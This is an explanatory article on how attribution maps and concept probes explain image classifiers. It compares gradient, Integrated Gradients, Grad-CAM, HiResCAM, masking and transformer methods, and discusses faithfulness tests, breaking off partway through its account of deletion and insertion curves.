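# Attribution Methods and Concept Probing as Explanations of Image Classifiers

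## What do attribution maps and concept probes each claim about a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores using numbers called weights, learned from labelled examples. Someone can read every weight and still not know why a particular photograph got its score. Attribution methods and concept probing are two ways to explain a trained network without altering it. An attribution method scores the pixels or regions of an image by how much they mattered to one prediction, producing a heatmap called an attribution map or saliency map. Concept probing tests whether the network internally represents a concept that a person can name, such as stripes or eyeglasses, and whether the output responds to it.

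Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two main reasons for wanting an explanation, which are troubleshooting a model and using one for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. The two overlap because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. One well-known system recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures. The tag was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model's builders wanted it to learn. Measuring accuracy will not reveal a shortcut if the test pictures carry the same tag. Auditors also worry that a property such as gender or race influences an output where it should not.

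### From pixels to logits

A computer stores a photograph of a zebra standing side-on in dry grass as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter, such as a vertical edge between dark and light. The sums for all positions form a new grid, called the filter's feature map. For an edge filter applied to the zebra photograph, the high values in the feature map would run along the borders of the stripes.

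A course handout from TU Delft (2022) gives the sizes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A layer of 12 filters turns a 32-by-32 image into 12 feature maps of 32 by 32. The next step replaces every negative number with zero. A pooling step then summarises neighbouring values, which shrinks each map to 16 by 16 and loses some precision about position. Larger networks repeat this cycle many times. Filters in later layers take earlier feature maps as input instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of features. They might respond first to edges that form parallel bands, and then to bands across something like the side of an animal. Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh describe the features at higher stages as more global, more invariant and more abstract.

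A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image. They vary from image to image, while the weights are fixed after training. All the activations of one layer can be written as a single list and treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The 12 pooled maps in the handout's example make a list of 3,072 numbers, so each photograph is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Photographs that produce similar activations lie close together in this space. Concept methods work in this space, while an attribution map assigns values to locations in the image.

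The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so each class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. With only two classes, and logits of 4 for zebra and 3 for horse, the zebra probability is about 73%. If the horse logit drops to 2, the zebra probability rises to about 88%, although the zebra logit hasn't changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit for this reason when generating images to represent a class. The goal was to show more of that class, and an image can also raise the probability by showing less of the others.

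Stanford University's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the full mapping from pixels to logits as "a single differentiable score function". Because the function is differentiable, it has a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes. If the zebra logit is 4.00 and brightening one pixel on the flank by one unit raises it to 4.02, the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel is roughly 0.02. A negative gradient would mean that brightening the pixel lowers the logit. Software computes the gradients for all the pixels together, in one backward pass through the layers. Gradients can also be computed with respect to activations in the middle of the network, where they measure how much the logit moves when one activation changes slightly and the remaining layers are run.

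A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Simonyan and colleagues treat it as a linear approximation to the network near one image, so a large gradient marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The gradient at the original photograph may be a poor guide to how the logit would change if somebody painted out the stripes altogether.

### One zebra, two explanations

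Suppose the network gives the photograph a high zebra logit. An attribution method returns a heatmap over the picture, bright on the flank and dim on the grass. Some methods compute the heatmap from gradients, and others cover parts of the image and record how the logit changes. Either way, the claim is that the flank pixels mattered more than the grass pixels for this logit and this photograph.

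The map does not show which feature of the flank the network used. The flank has black-and-white colouring, a banded texture and a barrel-shaped outline, and the map would be bright in the same place for any of them. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a woodpecker, the northern flicker, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. The map marks the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but a viewer cannot tell whether colour or shape was decisive. They also note that a single map superimposes many internal processes, so one bright patch may stand for several features at once. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) raise the same doubt in their survey *xAI-CV*, where they say that a highlighted patch could mean "bird beak" or merely "bright area".

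Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing. She objects to showing maps for the correct class alone, because maps that are nearly identical for every class cannot explain why the classifier chose one of them. This is a fair complaint about how people present maps, but the location a map highlights can still be useful. A map that was bright on a copyright tag and dark on the horse would be reason enough to go back to the training data.

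*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets the analyst define a concept such as "striped" by supplying example pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data or match any of its classes. From these examples the analyst obtains a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for the concept. The analyst then tests whether the zebra logit would rise if the activations moved slightly along that direction. This gives one number for the whole picture, the logit's response to stripedness, whereas a gradient map gives the logit's response to each pixel.

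A concept probe does not show where in the image a concept appears. A positive result for "striped" does not reveal whether the stripes were on the animal's flank, on its legs or on a slatted fence behind it. The result also covers only the concepts that somebody chose to test. If the network depends on dry grass and the analyst tests stripes, horses and the colour brown, the tests will miss the grass. Achtibat and colleagues count this as a limitation of testing for concepts chosen in advance, because an attribution map needs no such list and can reveal a background nobody had suspected. The gap between the two approaches remains, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still criticises many visual explanations for marking pixels without tying them to anything meaningful.

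Attribution maps and concept scores also usually differ in scope. An attribution map is a local explanation, which concerns one image, while a global explanation concerns a whole class or the model in general. Kim and colleagues imagine two cat photographs whose maps mark the ears with different brightness. Neither map shows how important ears are to the class "cat", so a person has to go through many maps and form an impression. Their TCAV score is global. It is the share of a class's images whose logit for that class would rise if activations moved slightly along the CAV. A high score for stripes doesn't show whether a particular zebra image is an exception, but the calculation produces a value for each image that an analyst could look up.

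An explanation's scope is separate from its subject matter. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to produce both a local map and a global picture, an artificial image that they adjusted step by step until the network gave it a high score for the chosen class. Gradient-based methods are therefore not necessarily local, and a concept method can explain a single image.

### Location, decodability and reliance

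Much of the confusion about these methods comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. In the zebra example, there are three claims someone might make.

A claim of location is about the image: the evidence for this output lies on the flank. This is what attribution maps offer.

A property is decodable from a layer if one can predict it from that layer's activations, for example whether the photograph contains stripes. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of work on language models whose argument also applies to images, points out that the original model is trained before the probe and only supplies activations to it. The probing experiment doesn't involve the model's own task, so the probe's accuracy shows what the activations contain but not whether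 the model uses any of it.

A claim of reliance is causal. It means, for example, that changing the stripes changes the zebra logit. The direct way to check is to intervene, for instance by editing the photograph to give the animal a plain brown coat while keeping its outline and the grass the same.

It is not unusual for a probe to decode information that the classifier doesn't use. For example, a probe may well be able to predict from a layer's activations whether a photograph was taken in sunshine, even though the weather doesn't affect the zebra logit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mention information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Negative results are also hard to interpret. A weak probe can miss a property that the activations encode in a form too complex for it to decode.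 If erasing stripe information from one layer leaves the output unchanged, the network may have a second copy of that information or another way to reach the same answer.

The concept test is harder to classify. Its first step, finding a direction that separates striped pictures from others, tests whether stripes can be decoded from the classifier's activations. The next step follows the logit's gradient along that direction, so it also involves the model's output. But it still measures only the effect of a small change to the activations, in a direction that an analyst derived from example pictures. Treating that change as equivalent to adding stripes to a zebra requires a further assumption, and Barez and colleagues hold that CAVs do not in general provide causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. That seems right as a default. A concept score is better evidence that the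 classifier relies on a concept than a probe's accuracy is, but weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the stripes.

Which claim a person needs depends on the task. For debugging, knowing which part of the image influenced the classifier is often enough to suspect a problem. Barez and colleagues list auditing for encoded sensitive information among the proper uses of probes. In such an audit, decodability is itself the concern. If someone can infer a medical condition from a stored face embedding (the vector that a face recognition model computes from a photograph), the harm does not depend on whether the model used that information. An accusation of bias, however, alleges that a property affected a decision, and neither a heatmap that highlights a face nor an accurate probe for gender proves that.

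### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of this assumes that the explanation is correct about the network, but an explanation can be convincing without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The bright flank in the zebra heatmap is highly plausible, since people also recognise zebras by their stripes. But a program that outlined the largest animal in every photograph, without using the network at all, would produce heatmaps that viewers found just as convincing.

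Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because people who could judge that would not need the explanation. They apply the same conclusion to tests of whether explanations help people do a task better, which seem objective. In their hypothetical example, a system for text highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions improve, yet none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. The same method would work with heatmaps on images of zebras.

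An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race. This would yield the explanation "because they are black", even though the original model doesn't use race. Rudin takes this as a reason to stop explaining opaque models where the stakes are high and to build models that people can follow directly. She also argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model.

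Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations are approximations and lose information, but they draw a milder conclusion, that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input and decide whether that is sufficient for the purpose. They also argue that even when a model's design is readable, the claim that it explains itself needs checking. This graded view is more practical for the classifiers discussed here, which are already trained and in use. However, there is no direct measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary from one model or task to another.

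## How do gradient-based methods assign importance to pixels?

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient of a class's logit into an attribution map, and researchers built most later gradient-based methods to fix faults in such maps. Some fixes change what the map's values mean, while others mainly make the map look cleaner, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

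### The plain gradient

For an image x and a class with logit S, the plain gradient map gives each pixel value xᵢ the score

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, S = w·x + b, where S is the class score, x holds the pixel values, w holds one weight for each value, and b is a constant. The larger a weight's absolute value, the more its pixel value affects the score. For a deep network, they replace the weights with the gradient of the class logit with respect to the pixel values. A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and its importance is the largest of their absolute values, which measures how sensitive the logit is to the colour channel that affects it most.

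Gradient-based maps carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a classifier trained only on whole-image labels. A map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they had to extend the most highlighted pixels to neighbouring areas of similar colour before drawing a box around the result. With five guesses per image, they were wrong 46.4% of the time, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for localisation.

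Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain why this often helps with photographs. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". They also found that a few pixels have extreme gradients, which can make the rest of the map look almost black. Software can prevent this by capping the values, for example at the 99th percentile, so a map's appearance depends partly on display choices.

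The plain gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. In a linear classifier, a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing to the logit but still gets a high score.

### Gradient times input

The obvious repair is to multiply each gradient by the pixel value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear classifier, the product of a pixel's value and its gradient is exactly what the pixel adds to the logit. In a deep network, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) note in *Not Just A Black Box*, this product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. For example, a pixel with a value of 100 and a gradient of 0.02 gets a score of 2, which is the estimated drop in the logit if the pixel were set to zero. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.02 as the pixel's value falls from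 100 to zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues also connect gradient times input to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP distributes the logit backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed to its input. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. For networks built from piecewise linear steps, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input if the sums include the constant terms.

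Multiplying by the input creates a new problem, because a pixel with the value zero always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Many networks receive images shifted so that zero is an average colour instead, and then pixels of that colour score zero. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the heatmap, which makes it look sharper, though some of that sharpness comes from the photograph rather than the network.

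### Guided backpropagation

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem randomly scattered. One approach to reducing the speckle changes how the backward pass handles rectified linear units (ReLUs), the steps that replace negative numbers with zero. An ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through a ReLU only if its input on the forward pass was positive. The DeconvNet of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal when that signal is negative. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), lets the signal through only if both the forward input and the backward signal are positive.

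| Value entering the ReLU | Signal coming back | Plain gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation departs from the true gradient in the second row. A signal of −2 means that increasing this feature would lower the zebra logit, but the method discards negative signals at every layer. The pixels therefore no longer receive the gradient of the logit, and a pixel's score no longer predicts how the logit would change. The score shows only that the pixel feeds into features whose signals are positive at each layer.

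Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps, but they barely depend on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Smilkov and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, guided backpropagation was the worst at separating two objects in a picture, and that it often failed on images with a uniform background. A likely reason is that its altered ReLU rule partly reconstructs the input image, as Nie and colleagues showed, so the maps will look sensible regardless of how the network used the image.

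### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the speckle may appear because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image, though they allow that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. To check, they moved an image in small steps towards a copy with a little random noise added. A person could not tell the two apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed sharply from step to step. A gradient that varies this much carries little information about the photograph as a person would understand it.

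SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies. If M(x) is the gradient map of image x, the smoothed map is

(1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

where n is the number of copies and the noise for each copy comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each score now describes the average sensitivity to a pixel in the neighbourhood of the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking results with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works on top of other gradient methods.

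The SmoothGrad paper judged its results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients, where "coherent" meant that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This is evidence of plausibility. The paper calls its explanation for the sharpening a conjecture and says there may be other causes.

The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also push a nearly white pixel above the maximum value an image can have, so the average includes the network's gradients at impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and reports that they made up as much as 12.6% of samples in one experiment.

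### Integrated Gradients

None of these methods deals with saturation, where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one input, x, and one ReLU, and its output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, only the input could have produced the output of 1, but the gradient is 0 because the function is flat there. Gradient times input therefore gives 2 × 0 = 0. Guided backpropagation gives 0 because the ReLU is inactive. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 also gives practically 0, since hardly any noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the function is sloped.

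The zebra's stripes can likewise have a small gradient in the full photograph, even though the logit would fall sharply without them. This happens if the logit rises as the stripes become visible and levels off once they are clear.

Shrikumar and colleagues tackled saturation with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes these differences back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input but are wired differently. They call the requirement that this never happen implementation invariance. Ordinary gradients meet it, so their own method uses ordinary gradients, but collects them along a path that starts at a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information. The formula for input i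 is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to explain, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the photograph fades in from black as α increases. The integral is the average gradient for that pixel during the fade, and the factor in front is the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value in the baseline.

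For the one-input network with baseline 0, the input along the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

This is an instance of a general property called completeness, that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

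Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. If the zebra logit is 8 for the photograph and 0 for the baseline, and the attributions of the flank pixels add up to 5, then the method attributes 5 of the 8 units to the flank. The values in a plain gradient map need not add up to the difference between the two logits.

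Completeness can also be used to check the calculation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over intermediate images, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 of them usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. In the one-input example, five steps would sample the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 and give 0.8 instead of 1, so the calculation needs more steps.

When the output is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, completeness can reduce an input's attribution just because another strong input is present. In an example that Shrikumar and colleagues give for DeepLIFT, one very strong input raises a probability from 0.5 to about 1 and receives an attribution of 0.5. If a second, equally strong input is present, each receives 0.25. The researchers recommend attributing the score before it is converted to a probability, where both inputs keep their full attribution.

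### Choosing a baseline

This method's attributions are relative to a baseline. In the one-input network, four different baselines give four different attributions at x = 2, all of which satisfy completeness: 2 from baseline −1, 1 from baseline 0, 0.5 from baseline 0.5, and 0 from baseline 1, where the output is already at its maximum.

The choice of baseline can also move credit from one pixel to another. Suppose a classifier detects a stripe by subtracting the right pixel's brightness from the left pixel's. If the left pixel is white (1) and the right pixel is black (0), the output is 1. A black baseline gives all the credit to the white pixel, because the black pixel never changes along the path. A white baseline gives all the credit to the black pixel, and a mid-grey baseline gives each pixel 0.5. The output at each baseline is 0, so the credit always adds up to 1, and nothing in the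 network makes one split more correct than the others. Similarly, a zebra's black stripes get no credit in a map made with a black baseline, because they already match the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. A low score alone isn't enough. A picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score is zero, but using it as the baseline would make the attributions partly reflect the altered picture. They use a black image for object recognition and note that random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner edges. This advice rules out bad baselines but does not settle the choice between black, white and grey in the stripe example.

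The mathematical case for Integrated Gradients is that it follows from reasonable requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the image, only the straight path always gives equal credit to two inputs that have the same values and play the same role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts several such proofs in the method's favour, but adds that each one fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. Reasonable alternatives exist outside those limits. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. From a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method that switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat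 subjective".

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps often look almost the same for different classes, as the "tiger cat" and "boxer" example showed. Grad-CAM avoids this by working at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer as the best compromise because its features are specific enough to separate classes and still have positions in the image.

The layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit S with respect to every cell of every channel, and averages the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel:

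αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

Aᵏ is the feature map of channel k. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

A positive weight means that strengthening this feature would, on average over the picture, raise the logit. For example, a layer might have two channels on a 2×2 grid, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. In the zebra photograph, channel 1 might respond to stripes and channel 2 to a saddle.

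| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.5 × channel 1 − 0.25 × channel 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two bottom cells both score 0 in the finished map, as a patch of empty sky would, even though the bottom left cell had strong evidence against the class and the bottom right had equal evidence for and against it. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to show only what supports the chosen class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than that class and located objects less well. Finding what counted against a class requires looking at the values before the ReLU.

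Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they come from a small grid. In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 14×14 cells for an image of 224×224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a 16×16-pixel block. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs typical of these heatmaps, but the outline of a blob is no more precise than the original grid. A cell's value can also depend on pixels well outside its own block. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers are much worse at distinguishing classes.

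The Grad-CAM paper also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM selects the region, but guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail, so the detail is no more trustworthy than it is in guided backpropagation alone.

### HiResCAM

Averaging the gradients within a channel assumes that a feature has the same effect wherever it occurs. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that this can highlight places that did not raise the logit. Their repair is to leave out the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient, adding up the channels afterwards:

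heatmap = Σ (∂S/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Suppose the gradients in the 2×2 example have the values below. They average to 0.5 and −0.25, the same weights as before.

| Position | Gradient, channel 1 | Gradient, channel 2 | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.8 | −0.5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2 | −2 |
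| Bottom right | 0.2 | −0.75 | −2.6 | 0 |

In the bottom-left cell, channel 2 has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.25, which HiResCAM multiplies to get +2. Grad-CAM multiplied the activation by the channel's average gradient of −0.25 and got −2. After the ReLU, Grad-CAM would leave the cell dark and HiResCAM would highlight it.

HiResCAM is exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. In such a network, the HiResCAM values in the table, which add up to 3.4, would equal the logit minus its constant. HiResCAM therefore satisfies completeness here, with a baseline of zero activations. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied to the input image would be gradient times input. It works better near the end of the network because there are fewer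 layers between the activations and the logit to make the gradient misleading.

In networks that average each feature map to one number before the final layer, such as the ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore give identical maps, which also match those of class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that uses the final layer's weights directly. Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. Where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last feature map, not to individual pixels.

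Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on two networks that they had modified so that the methods would differ. They measured how far each method's maps were from the locations the network used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM in all 20 object classes and above zero for Grad-CAM. However, they defined the locations used by the same product that HiResCAM computes, so its score of zero was guaranteed, and the result shows only how far Grad-CAM departs from that definition. Their survey is more informative. They showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. People would therefore probably find the less faithful method's maps more convincing. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes gave the impression that a network had diagnosed a lung problem from the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM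 highlighted the lungs.

### Masking the input instead

The methods so far all compute importance from gradients. Another approach is to cover part of the image, run the network again, and record how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* did this in 2013, covering one portion of the image at a time.

*RISE* (2018) instead uses many random masks, each covering several areas at once. It generates each mask as a coarse grid of kept and dropped cells, enlarges it to the size of the image and shifts it slightly at random. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's score is essentially the average output over the masked images in which that pixel remains visible. If the zebra probability averages 0.7 when a flank pixel is visible and 0.4 when a grass pixel is visible, the pixels score 0.7 and 0.4. The grass pixel scores above zero because the flank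 is visible in some of the same images.

To explain an image's classification, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into segments of similar pixels and hides random combinations of them. It then finds the linear model that best predicts the network's output from which segments are visible. A segment's importance is its weight in that model. The weights depend on the random sample and on other choices in the fitting, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the resulting uncertainty.

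Neither method needs access to the network's weights. Both also measure the effect of a real, often large change to the picture, so they come closer than a gradient does to testing what the network relies on. But a photograph with grey holes may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output could drop for that reason alone, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn about tests that alter pixels. Choosing what to put in the holes raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. Masking is also slow, since one map takes many runs of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted very similar regions to occlusion with orders of magnitude less computation.

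### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no stack of convolutional layers. A transformer divides the image into square patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. The common ViT-B/16 model uses patches of 16×16 pixels, which makes 196 tokens for a 224×224 image. In each self-attention layer, every token receives information from the others in proportion to attention weights, which the network computes separately for each image. In the usual design, the classifier computes the logits from one extra token, which collects information from the patches through these layers.

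A transformer is still differentiable, so plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work without modification. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps, so a transformer needs a substitute for them. Attention weights are an obvious candidate because they already resemble importance scores. Attention rollout multiplies these weights from layer to layer. If the extra token gives a weight of 0.5 to token B in the last layer, and B gave 0.6 to token A in the layer before, the route from A through B to the extra token has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

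Rollout cannot produce different maps for "zebra" and "horse", because the attention weights are the same whichever class one asks about. It also accounts only for attention, although each layer transforms the tokens individually as well. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) warns that propagation methods may under-represent computation outside attention.

Relevance propagation avoids the first weakness because it starts from the output for a chosen class, but its original rules do not cover self-attention. They assume that a neuron's inputs arrive through fixed weights, whereas self-attention multiplies an attention weight by a token's content, and both depend on the image. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the content is 4, so the product is 2. Gradient times input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to each factor, for a total of 4, which is twice the product. Gradient times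 input therefore no longer agrees with relevance propagation here. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would assign 1 to each factor.

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle attention. According to Schinagl and colleagues, Transformer-Attribution adds propagation rules for the self-attention layers and combines them with gradients, while LeGrad uses the gradient with respect to the attention scores directly as the measure of importance. Both methods make the result depend on the class, but they work only on Transformers. A map built from attention also has just one value per patch, which gives the same 14×14 grid as Grad-CAM on VGG, so it has to be enlarged in the same way.

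Transformers have an advantage for masking because they can process a variable number of tokens. A method called TIS uses this to remove patches from the input entirely instead of painting them over, which avoids having to choose a fill colour. The network may still respond oddly when most patches are missing.

Schinagl and colleagues' own method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution, aims to overcome the limits of the patch grid by training a second network to score every pixel. The network is trained so that removing pixels in order of their score makes the class probability fall quickly, and adding them back in the same order makes it rise quickly. Sorting pixels makes training difficult because a small change in a score has no effect until two pixels swap places. The method therefore uses a soft ranking, in which a pixel can be partly in the top group, so that small score changes affect the training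 objective. Producing a map then takes a single pass through the second network, with a few optional gradient steps to adapt it to the image.

Schinagl and colleagues report sharper maps that follow the outlines of objects, especially for transformers, and consistently better numerical results. Following outlines makes a map more plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the classifier. The method's removal and restoration goals are soft versions of the deletion and insertion tests that researchers commonly use to grade attribution maps. Because the method is trained to do well on these tests, good scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they would be for a method that never used them.

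## How can we tell whether an attribution map reflects the model?

Nobody knows in advance what the correct attribution map for a trained network looks like, so researchers test maps indirectly. Most tests change the image and record how the output changes, or change the network and record how the map changes. A map can pass any of these tests while having little to do with the network, or fail while describing it well.

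### Overlap with the object

The simplest test compares the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. To compute one common score, intersection over union, the tester draws a second box around the brightest part of the map, then divides the area both boxes cover by the area at least one of them covers. If each box covers 100 cells and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. The tester can also check whether the brightest pixel lies inside the object, or measure what share of the total attribution falls there.

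Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that tests based on overlap assume a known correct explanation, such as the object's outline. But if a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and scores close to zero, while an outline of the horse scores almost perfectly. High overlap is therefore evidence that a map is plausible, not that it reflects the model, unless the tester has another reason to know which part of the picture the network must be using.

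*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's output to test attribution maps for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The test covers the pixels outside the object that score highest on the map and measures how much the network's output for the object changes. A large change counts against the map. But a large change also shows that the network used those pixels, so the map may be right and the problem may be in the network.

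### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test, which appeared together with RISE in 2018, replaces pixels in order of attributed importance and records the class probability after each step. With N pixels, the score is the average height of the resulting curve:

deletion score = (1/N) × Σ f(image with its top k pixels replaced), for k = 1 to N

Here f is the probability of the class. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability falls early and the score is low. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high score.

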